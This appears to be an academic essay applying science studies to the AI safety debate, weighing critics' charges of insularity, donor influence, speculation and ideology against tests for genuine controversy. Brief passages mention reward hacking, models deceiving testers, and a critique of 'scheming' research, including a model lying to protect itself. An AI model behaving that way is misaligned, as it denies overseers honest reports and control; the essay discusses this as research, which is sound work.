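Advocates of AI safety can also point out that the people who dismissed the risk had an interest in doing so, since their careers depended on progress in AI and some worked for firms that hoped to sell the results. Outsiders can take this into account without technical knowledge. Collins and Evans call the ability to judge a claim by its source "discrimination", and one question they recommend asking is whether a claim is so self-serving as to cause concern. Members of the public already reason this way. In a 2001 British poll that Collins and Evans cite, 65 per cent said they would generally trust scientists to tell the truth, and other surveys suggest that the figure falls substantially when the scientist works for government or industry.

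Commercial interest may influence the views of researchers in firms today, as the UCL survey suggested, but it is a poor explanation for the early dismissals, because there was much less to sell in 2009. Reputation probably mattered more. The field had been through several cycles of hype, so its researchers had good reason to keep their distance from anyone who promised or warned of superintelligence. A researcher's employer also didn't determine their views. Horvitz worked for Microsoft and did more than most professors to keep the long-term question open.

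Bloor's rule of symmetry requires the same scrutiny of the critics. MIRI depended on donors who thought the danger was real and neglected. The Future of Humanity Institute existed to study such dangers, and a philosopher who had written a book about superintelligence would have lost readers if everyone had agreed that it was impossible. These interests do not prove that the critics were insincere, just as a software company salary does not prove that a researcher was. In the air pollution case, the residents had an interest in finding benzene, and the refinery had an interest in their not finding it. The government laboratory's tests counted as evidence because people could accept them without trusting either side. Before 2015, AI safety researchers made few claims that a laboratory could test in this way.

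## Which STS arguments count against AI safety?

STS scholars who write about AI safety today usually see it as a community with rich donors, jobs at the leading companies and the attention of ministers, rather than as a group of ignored critics. They ask it the questions they used to ask official experts. Together with allies in philosophy, law and computer science, they make six main complaints: the community is closed, a few donors steer it, it looks after too narrow a range of people, it treats speculation as knowledge, its warnings advertise the technology, and its ideas come from a dubious ideology. If correct, some of these complaints would give people less reason to believe the warnings, while others would only show that AI safety researchers should have less say over priorities.

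### A closed community

Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads papers posted on the same forums. She got her reading, friends, career plan and idea of good research from the community, and the colleagues who check her work could easily have got theirs there too.

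*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which summarises the study, mentions close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warns of a monoculture. Some insiders share this concern. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to get outside the movement's "filter bubble". It cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks academic publishing subjects ideas to scrutiny that they don't get on blogs and forums.

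If the STS critics are right, agreement within the AI safety community is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement among a hundred people who read the same book and discussed it on the same forum adds much less support to the book's argument than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same conclusion separately.

One reader defended the field in reply to Transformer's article on its insularity. The reader said that most trainees at MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that the people behind the year's two most widely shared accounts of AI's future, which take opposite views, had worked together closely. This is one reader's word, but some figures also count against the charge of insularity. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is itself critical of the field, counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, with 97.1 per cent at venues for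 machine learning and language processing and the other 63 at three ethics venues. The count evidently covered no other kind of venue, so it cannot show how much discussion stayed on the forums. Many of the people who wrote these papers may also have no link with effective altruism. Still, more than 2,000 papers that satisfied mainstream reviewers are hard to reconcile with the claim that the field talks only to itself.

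The bigger gap in Ahmed and colleagues' case is the lack of a comparison. They describe one community in depth, but physicists and STS scholars also have jargon, reputations and private mailing lists. Until somebody studies another field in the same way, we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed.

### Donors who choose the experts

A community can be open to argument and still depend on a few donors. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compared how effective altruists decide what to fund in tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. They drew on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism (the movement to change the human condition through technology), and 15 more about AI safety.

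Their best evidence is Holden Karnofsky's change of mind. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later ran Open Philanthropy. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to the institute that became MIRI, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He said he knew little about AI, and that few of the people who should know more had endorsed the institute. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had reversed its position after a "shallow investigation", a series of informal talks with researchers and investors who had publicly warned about global catastrophes. Karnofsky now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

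Open Philanthropy was therefore judging who was an expert as well as paying for research. It decided that the established experts were not experts on this question and that the people it might fund came closest, after consulting mostly people who were already worried. Collins and Evans would agree with Karnofsky about the established experts, but not that Bostrom or MIRI's staff had become experts by thinking about the question for a long time.

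Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus between 2016 and 2023. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems in machine learning systems, such as harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano wrote it with two others, and the same four advised Open Philanthropy on its evaluation of MIRI that year. So a very small circle was advising the main funder and writing the field's agenda. In this case their influence brought the field closer to the mainstream, since any machine learning researcher could test a system for reward hacking, but few could assess MIRI's logic.

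Ordinary research funding also influences what people study. A computer science professor told the interviewers that if he worked on AI safety, "I would stop getting funding", and could not support as many students. A graduate student, by contrast, took up AI safety after thinking about population ethics, which asks how to value the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. He had previously resisted the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. His story shows how somebody could come to work on a danger they think unlikely, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is.

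Donors can decide which questions people study, but they have less power over the answers when outsiders can check them. Taillandier and colleagues found people in the movement arguing about its turn to AI and, unlike some critics, do not treat that turn as proof of a basic flaw in its reasoning. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leadership might seem out of touch with other members, and a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute said he hoped the new priorities were not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, put a great deal of money into the community in 2022 and dissolved the same year when the exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still strong afterwards.

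### Safety for whom?

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) made the best-known case that the field's agenda is too narrow. Writing in *Science*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and that the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models. They argued that the technical agenda the companies and the government were adopting could not answer the critical questions, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute adds that other industries where failures kill people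 have repeatedly made the mistake of treating safety as a purely technical problem. For example, a program that reads hospital scans may pass every test and still do harm if tired doctors stop checking its results.

The figures in *Whose Safety?* are good evidence for this complaint. Of the safety papers, 72 per cent are about working out what happens inside a model, attacking models to find their faults, or training them to behave as intended. Nearly all the safety papers (93.8 per cent) rely on automated measurements, compared with 68.5 per cent of papers on AI ethics. About 1 per cent of the safety papers study people, 0.8 per cent use evidence from systems in use, and 0.4 per cent audit a system.

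The same study finds that catastrophic risks, which the field stresses in public, are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers. Most of these papers are about existing models, which weakens the criticism that AI safety researchers spend their time on science fiction. But the finding also supports a different criticism, that the field raises money and attention by warning of catastrophe and mostly publishes on other problems. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since someone who studies how today's models deceive their testers may be doing so with more dangerous models in mind.

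Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks "safety for whom?" and argues that talk of existential risk refers to humanity in general, and so hides the fact that existing systems harm some groups much more than others. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave the example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit faked photographs, and asked whether that was not existential for her.

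The people who speak for AI safety are not representative of humanity. According to surveys cited by Taillandier and colleagues, effective altruists are mostly white men aged 25 to 34, and more than 90 per cent have a degree. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability in AI (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). One of the hosts, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, said that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know things that researchers do not.

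Who works in a field affects what its researchers worry about. In the UCL survey, 8 per cent of women named bias as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 4 per cent of men. But the same objection applies to mainstream machine learning. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research as dominated by white and Asian, English-speaking men, and 81 per cent of the UCL survey's respondents were men. Replacing safety researchers with mainstream machine learning researchers would not make the group much more representative.

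The question "safety for whom?" is easy to answer about extinction, because everybody would die, but much harder to answer about the remedies. Wang's example is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. People defend it as a safety measure because it limits who can build the most capable systems, but it also serves American commercial interests and could worsen a rivalry that is dangerous in itself. Someone can accept that the risk of extinction is real and still object to a remedy because of who would gain from it.

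The critics disagree about what to do with the word "safety". Wang calls it a boundary object, an STS term for something that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used it to mean protection against discrimination as well as accidents, while California's bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang thinks that because the word's meaning is open, people can argue over it and improve it.

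Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, would rather avoid the banner of AI safety. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, draws on Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration defined Black Americans' right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". That gave "lawful" violence by the police more legitimacy, and reformers ended up improving police procedures instead of reducing police power. Chen fears that campaigners who accept the banner will win only audits and reporting rules, while companies go on collecting data and weakening workers. This analogy is not evidence that the same has happened with AI. If Chen is right, the argument also counts against Lazar and Nelson's remedy, which is to broaden AI safety rather than abandon it.

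### Speculation with numbers attached

The complaint that bears most directly on whether the warnings are true is about the quality of the arguments for them. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work in technology assessment, reviewed the academic literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly publications, for works that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". To qualify, a work had to be in English and mainly about existential risk. They found 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. Screening the abstracts left 110. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these, and they kept 81.

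Bareis and colleagues found that many of these works defined AI by its rivalry with humans. A considerable proportion defined dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or some other mental state, and tended to assume without argument that machines would acquire it. Probability estimates were very common. One writer concluded that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another gave a 5 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within a few years, and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make guesses look objective and turn the people who offer them into experts on the future. They also found that almost none of the works discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics.

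That last finding is the most damaging, because when anyone builds a very capable machine depends on money and hardware, and a forecast that ignores both is of little use. Thorstad, the critic of blogs and forums, wrote one of the few exceptions in the collection, arguing that hardware was improving more slowly and that research was becoming less productive. Unlike most claims in the literature, his concern measurable trends, so later measurements can support or refute them.

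The finding about consciousness matters less. It shows that some writers rely on a weak argument, but Dafoe and Russell's better argument, about badly chosen objectives, does not depend on a machine being conscious.

It is also hard to tell how common each fault was, because Bareis and colleagues write "many" and "a considerable proportion" without giving counts. They could mean 20 of the 81 works or 60. They also drew the works from two indexes, which left out the forums and preprints where much of the field's debate took place. They acknowledge that the indexes do not cover every view and suspect that critics of the idea of existential risk publish elsewhere, but some of its ablest defenders do too. Finally, they kept only works that were mainly about existential risk. Peer-reviewed safety papers almost never discuss catastrophe, so this rule would have excluded most of the 2,000-odd papers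 in *Whose Safety?*. The review therefore covers people who write about extinction and provides little evidence about people who do safety research.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritize. They call them "wishful worries", David Brock's phrase for problems that it would be nice to have. But they also say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures. If so, the faults of 81 works may show that the case is badly made, but not that the danger is implausible.

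An advocate of AI safety can add that some dangers give no evidence in advance. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Its record had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings, and a policy of acting only on past harm would have approved the tenth flight. The example is a good reply to anyone who demands a disaster before acting, but it is less helpful to more speculative warnings, because the engineers who objected to the launch were worried about a specific rocket part in cold weather.

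Symmetry requires asking whether the sceptics speculate as well. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues respond to the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had gathered signatures for a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They argue that a machine would need us alive until it could run mines, power stations and chip factories by itself. Getting to that point would take a long time, and people could intervene at every stage. This is a real argument, because they identify what would have to happen first and what to watch for. But they also say that a superintelligence would presumably see how much it depends on people and try to preserve them. That is a guess about the motives of a machine that does not exist, which is what Bareis and colleagues object to.

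Richards and colleagues also compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite punishment makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is. They are right that an enormous harm multiplied by a tiny probability should not settle public policy. But the typical estimate in the AI Impacts surveys was 5 or 10 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of an enormous harm is worth taking seriously even if the harm is finite. Their objection works only if those estimates are far too high, which is the point in dispute.

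### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think warnings about AI's dangers help sell AI. Chen reports the charge that "doomers" distract the public from their own business stake in the spread of AI. Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies promote the idea of AGI to raise their value, and that a firm that sells AI can be sure of attention when it warns of uncontrollable AI.

A warning that an AI system could outwit humanity is also a claim that the system is extraordinarily capable, which investors may like to hear. The warning draws attention away from the faults of the version already on sale, and it may encourage rules that favour large firms. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on releasing models openly would make sense as a precaution against a rogue machine, but could make it harder to prevent monopolies.

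The evidence for these claims is thin. Chen reports what other critics say, and Bareis and colleagues reason from the companies' incentives. Neither shows that a company gained customers or investment by issuing a warning. The critics can point out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the public statements on AI risk, but so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most distinguished scientists.

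Turing and Wiener also voiced the worry long before the companies existed. But its age does not explain why so many newspapers and ministers took it up after 2022. An old and sincere worry can spread because it has begun to serve someone's interests, just as a drug company may fund a patients' group that was campaigning long before the company had a drug to sell.

The campaigners' behaviour is better evidence. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable for harm. California's governor vetoed it in 2024. A group whose purpose was to advertise AI companies would be unlikely to ask legislators to make them liable. The bill is weaker evidence of the companies' motives, since a company can warn of a danger in general and still oppose any particular law against it.

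Companies can also benefit from reassurance about AI risk. A Google vice-president co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which suggests that most AI researchers would not want governments to regulate their field like the nuclear industry. This doesn't discredit the article, whose other named writers are university professors. But if both a warning and a denial can serve a company's interests, nobody can use those interests to work out which is true.

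### Ideology

*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the worry about existential risk to a family of movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Bareis and colleagues describe it as mapping the ideological origins of the debate and the historical roots of each movement. The paper's subtitle connects the pursuit of AGI with eugenics and the promise of utopia.

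Interviews by other researchers support part of this history. Taillandier and colleagues describe MIRI as a transhumanist organisation, and a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute told them that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The Singularity Institute's original aim shows that the early leaders of AI safety did hope technology would transform human life.

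Where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and Field used correlations to analyse his survey of AI researchers without endorsing eugenics. STS scholars ought to accept this easily, since under Bloor's rule true beliefs have social causes as much as false ones do. Finding the social causes of a belief therefore cannot count against it.

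A claim's origins matter more when the public has to take somebody's word for it. Like the Cumbrian farmers who remembered the 1957 fire, people who cannot assess a forecast of machine takeover may ask who made it and what future they hope for. The answer is a reason to be cautious about the forecast and a good reason to have somebody else check it.

Ideology also affects priorities. Extinction seems worse to longtermists because they count the loss of everyone who might otherwise have lived. Bareis and colleagues say that longtermists value all possible future people above those now alive, whereas Taillandier and colleagues describe the milder view that future welfare should be given much more weight than it is now. On either definition, someone who rejects longtermism has less reason to put extinction ahead of every other problem, but they still have some, because extinction would also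 kill everyone now alive.

Grouping people by ideology can hide what they disagree about. Bareis and colleagues list the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy, although he is one of its best-known opponents. People in these movements can also change their minds, as Torres has. Torres had earlier taken the danger seriously, and wrote one of the papers in their collection, which warned that AGI might last only a moment before giving way to something far more capable than people.

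Bloor's rule also applies to the critics in STS. Taillandier and colleagues found that effective altruists redefine problems so that their own skills become relevant. When Lazar and Nelson say that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of AI, or when Bareis and colleagues regret the lack of contributions from the social sciences, they are also asking for more of the kind of work they and their colleagues do. They may well be right, since studies of people in safety research are scarce, but a safety researcher could likewise be right in proposing work that calls for his own skills.

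### Counting researchers against a minority

O'Donovan and colleagues use the opinions of thousands of working AI researchers to challenge a prominent minority, although STS scholars like them have more often used minority views to challenge most experts. If someone had asked radiation scientists in 1986 what worried them most about the Chernobyl fallout, few would have mentioned acid peat or the effect of fences on hill sheep, and nobody in STS would have used that result to correct the farmers.

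The team objected to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters. They wanted to know whether public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, represents what researchers think, and they do not claim that the majority must be right. They conclude that opinion within AI research is far more diverse than the public hears and, following the STS scholar Michel Callon, that people should nurture this diversity and make it public. Drawing on feminist sociology, they also expected researchers in marginalised groups to have different priorities, and the difference between men and women over bias fits this expectation.

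So far this is consistent with the defence of the farmers. STS scholars took an interest in the farmers because officials were not listening to them, not because they were few. In the AI debate, an ordinary researcher who worries about misuse may find it harder to be heard than someone who worries about extinction, whose side includes billionaires and a Nobel laureate, Hinton.

But the team also calls its low figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's priorities, and ends by urging policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already cause clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The figure can correct a false impression of what researchers think, but it can correct a view of what deserves attention only if researchers' opinions have some authority on that question, and the team has denied them any special authority over the future. If researchers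 cannot foresee whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the fact that few of them rank it as their top worry is not evidence that it won't.

The rest of the survey shows the difficulty with dismissing a concern because few respondents ranked it first. Only 0.1 per cent of respondents, or about four people, named lack of public participation in decisions about AI as their greatest worry. The environment got 1.3 per cent, inequality 3.8, and bias, a central concern of AI ethics, 4.5, barely ahead of alignment and control. Yet the paper closes with a call for more public dialogue, and the team rightly does not treat the 0.1 per cent as an argument against it. The case for consulting the public does not depend on how many engineers name its absence as their greatest fear, and neither does the case for worrying about extinction.

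The team could reply that governments have limited attention and that the minority of researchers worried about extinction has received more than its share. That would be a fair argument, but it requires a measure of how governments divide their attention, which a survey of researchers cannot provide. Without one, the team's case for diversity applies as much to the researchers who named existential risk as to the four who named participation. It is a reason for ministers to listen to a wider range of researchers, but not to stop listening to any of them.

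## How can useful dissent be told from baseless dissent?

A rule that protects every minority from expert opinion also protects minorities who are wrong or dishonest. Tobacco companies exploited this decades ago. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, quotes a tobacco executive who wrote that "doubt is our product", because doubt competed with the facts in the public's mind and created a controversy. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how conservative think tanks later used the same tactic against climate science. Demeritt (2006) describes a leaked Republican strategy paper that advised candidates to "challenge the science" of global warming, since voters' views would depend on whether they thought the science was settled.

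In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), Bruno Latour asked whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies, now that people who denied global warming were using its arguments. Scott, Richards and Martin's claim that a neutral analysis helps the less credible side raises the same problem, because in the dispute over smoking that side was the cigarette industry.

Unlike the tobacco and oil companies, which denied a danger that most specialists accepted, AI safety researchers assert a danger that most specialists had hardly examined. This matters because a false denial lets harm continue, while a false alarm usually leads only to unnecessary precautions. But some false alarms have done harm, and Weinel describes two. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield told a press conference that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism, and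 that three separate injections would be safer. Britain's health service replied that children might catch the diseases while waiting for the later injections. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, said that the drug AZT was too toxic to give to pregnant women with HIV. AZT roughly halved the risk that a mother would infect her baby, but the government did not provide it until 2003, when courts forced it to.

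AI safety researchers therefore cannot excuse themselves on the grounds that they are warning people rather than reassuring them. They have to show that their warnings differ from Wakefield's. Philosophers and sociologists have proposed several tests, based on how a community handles criticism, whether experts really disagree, who would bear the consequences of a mistake, and whether earlier predictions came true.

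### Open criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino thinks objectivity belongs to communities, because people with different assumptions notice each other's mistakes. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists her four conditions for objectivity. A community must have recognised venues for criticism, critics must appeal to shared public standards, the community must respond to criticism, and qualified people must have equal intellectual authority. Longino calls the last condition "tempered" equality because it allows for differences in knowledge but not in rank.

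Around 2010 neither side met Longino's conditions in dealing with the other. Machine learning had conferences and journals, but AI safety's advocates submitted very little to them, and the AAAI panel included nobody from their institutes. Anyone could criticise an essay on LessWrong and get a long reply, but few machine learning researchers went there. The two groups also lacked common standards, as the 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers confirmed. By these conditions, both the profession's dismissal of AI safety and the confidence of AI safety's advocates deserved little weight.

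By 2026, AI safety researchers had venues in which to publish. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, counted 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, nearly 45 per cent of them purely on safety. *AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found increasing growth since 2016. But the largest group of papers in that review deals with noisy data and outliers, which is ordinary reliability engineering, so the growth overstates how far the outside critics' own concerns have reached the journals.

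The outsiders still hold much of their discussion on LessWrong and on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that grew out of LessWrong. According to Transformer, authors join the Alignment Forum by earning "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and the forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. The forum therefore doesn't meet Longino's condition of equal authority, because a qualified newcomer must first earn the trust of the people whose ideas she may want to criticise.

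In 2023 Krueger, the Montreal professor, reported the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in academic venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. None of them said that reviewers were unfair or unable to judge the work, as Soares had argued about MIRI. The first reason is a poor one under Longino's conditions.

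Others gave the publication Transformer better reasons for not waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often bad. Overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews, and one leading conference has extended its ethics statement to condemn this. Like AI safety researchers, most machine learning researchers now post papers online before peer review.

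Insularity still has drawbacks. Researchers in natural language processing complained to the magazine Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside a model, ignore mainstream venues and so "rediscover" methods that already exist. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the AI safety field's largest donor. This makes its criticism of the donor's own circle a little more credible, but the magazine may also have been gentler with the donor than an independent one would have been.

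Roytburg and Miller's study of insularity measures the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, so it cannot show whether safety researchers keep apart from the rest of machine learning. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The figure was 73.5 per cent among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent among those involving an ethics researcher. These three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation had only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out people who had worked on both subjects or assigned each of them to one side. Such people made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, so the 83.1 per cent figure may exaggerate the divide.

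Researchers still lack shared standards of evidence in some areas. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that research on human subjects is valuable, but they disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Technical researchers valued such studies less and were less likely to work with other disciplines. One interviewee complained of colleagues' "obsession with a single metric". Interviewees had volunteered and probably liked human research already, so the study is better evidence of the disagreement than of which side is right.

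### Real and counterfeit controversies

Weinel wanted to help ministers who must decide quickly whether experts really disagree. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin. He sends out a press release, newspapers print it, worried citizens form pressure groups, and cancer specialists reject the claim. A minister who took this dispute seriously would have to take any dispute seriously. Weinel calls it a counterfeit scientific controversy and proposes four criteria for a genuine one. In his view, governments should ignore a dispute that fails any of them.

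Dissenters must try to fit their claim with existing science, changing only what they have to. A book chapter that South Africa's health minister circulated to provincial officials fails this criterion because it blamed HIV on aliens and the Illuminati. The person who starts the controversy must also have relevant expertise, which can come from working among specialists or from long practice, as the Cumbrian farmers' did. Mbeki fails this criterion because he had read about AZT on the internet and spoken briefly to a few scientists. Weinel calls this "primary source knowledge" and thinks it inadequate, because someone who only reads papers cannot tell which ones specialists take seriously.

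Research must support the claim, although experiments, theory and careful observation by unqualified people all count. Wakefield had published a paper, but it described 12 children and stated that it had not proved a link between the vaccine and their condition. Finally, experts must still be arguing about the claim. In the early 1990s the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied Congress against paying for a new gravitational-wave detector, and claimed that his own cheaper device was just as sensitive. He had expertise and publications, but his colleagues had already rejected the claim at conferences in the 1980s. Their rejections were not published because nearly everybody in the field knew he was wrong.

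| Weinel's criterion | AI safety in about 2010 | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fits with existing science | Yes; it drew on probability, logic and decision theory | Yes; much of it is experiments on existing models |
| Expertise of those making the claim | Turing, Wiener and Good had it; most of those then pressing the claim had little training in machine learning | Includes Hinton, Bengio and other leading researchers |
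| Research behind the claim | Some philosophy and a few theoretical papers | Many studies of misbehaving models, few bearing directly on extinction |
| Live argument among experts | Hardly any | Yes; surveyed researchers are divided |

On a strict reading of Weinel's criteria, the controversy over AI safety in 2010 was counterfeit, mainly because experts were not arguing about it. But a profession can make a claim fail this test by ignoring it. Weinel accepts this and counts an idea that specialists never bothered to refute as implicitly rejected, though he says it may still be true and that governments simply should not act on it yet. This was reasonable advice for a minister in 2010, who could have done little about superintelligence anyway, but it would have been bad advice for a research funder, since even the AAAI panel had wanted some research done.

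Weinel's rule also doesn't distinguish arguments that experts have considered and rejected from arguments they have neglected. Physicists stopped listening to Weber only after hearing him out, whereas most AI researchers had not heard the safety argument. The AAAI panel came closest to giving it a hearing, but published its conclusion without its reasons. An outsider would have seen the same silence in both cases. To tell them apart, the outsider would have had to ask several people in the profession what exactly they thought was wrong with the argument.

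As of 2026, AI safety meets all four criteria, at least for the claim that advanced systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. Much less research supports the larger claim that such systems will probably kill everyone. Wakefield claimed more at a press conference than his paper supported, and campaigners make the same error whenever they present a laboratory study of a deceptive model as evidence that extinction is likely.

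### Who pays for a mistake

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, examine when dissent slows science down. They build on the idea of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Evidence is never conclusive, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a company should want stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

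Researchers' methods also affect which mistakes they are likely to make. Bisphenol A is a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies linked low doses of it to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This reduced the risk of a false alarm, which would have hurt the manufacturers, but raised the risk of missing a real danger to the public. It also broke toxicologists' convention of choosing animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

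According to Biddle and Leuschner, dissent from a hypothesis harms science if wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, the research avoids risks to producers by accepting risks to the public, and those two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann and two colleagues that shows temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed that the statistical method had produced the graph's shape, but they had discarded part of the warming signal as noise. The *Wall Street Journal* portrayed McIntyre as a fearless outsider exposing a weak consensus, and a congressman then demanded Mann's records and held hearings. A National Academy of Sciences report supported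 the graph's main finding, but Mann had lost time and needed lawyers. Biddle and Leuschner suspect other climate scientists became more cautious, though they admit this needs more study.

AI safety does not meet Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions for harmful dissent. In 2010 its advocates rejected the hypothesis that people would keep control of AI. If they were wrong, the false alarm would mostly harm those who build the technology, so they were accepting risks to producers to avoid risks to the public. Biddle and Leuschner describe the opposite, and this would be true however bad the research was. But the four conditions are sufficient for harmful dissent, not necessary, so AI safety could still be harmful without meeting them. False alarms about AI can also harm the public, for example by delaying a useful medicine, and, as the field's critics point out, new rules can favour large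 producers.

In 2026 the account fits some people who deny the danger better than it fits AI safety researchers. A company that declared its model safe after testing it only where trouble was unlikely would resemble the firms that chose the insensitive rats. Even then, the risks would not divide neatly between the company and the public, because extinction would kill the company's executives too, although most of the profits from skipping precautions would go to the company.

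*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a reply to Biddle and Leuschner, argues that skewed science and its effective dissemination to the public together produce harmful dissent, while political motives and severe consequences only facilitate it. This account applies equally to people who deny a danger and people who assert one, so it would cover Wakefield's warnings about the MMR vaccine. AI safety researchers now meet the dissemination condition, since their warnings reached few people in 2010 and now reach a wide public. On this account, whether their dissent is harmful therefore depends on whether their research is skewed.

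### Is the research skewed?

In 2025 a team led by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers reported that their animals were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee named Nim, later reviewed the film and found that Nim was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield's team thinks that researchers studying scheming make similar mistakes by attributing human traits to AI systems too readily, relying on striking anecdotes, and often working without a clear hypothesis or a proper control.

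Summerfield and colleagues also blame the community that studies rogue behaviour in AI. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that most of the papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit group that has long argued that AGI may be near. Sincere concern may lead these researchers to over-interpret what looks like rogue behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

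The criticism is fair, though it does not show that models never scheme, and researchers can address it with experiments. If one researcher thinks a model lied to protect itself, another can remove the part of the instructions that made lying useful and see whether the lies stop. This is easier with a model than with an ape because anyone with access to the model can run the same test thousands of times, though companies control access to the most capable models.

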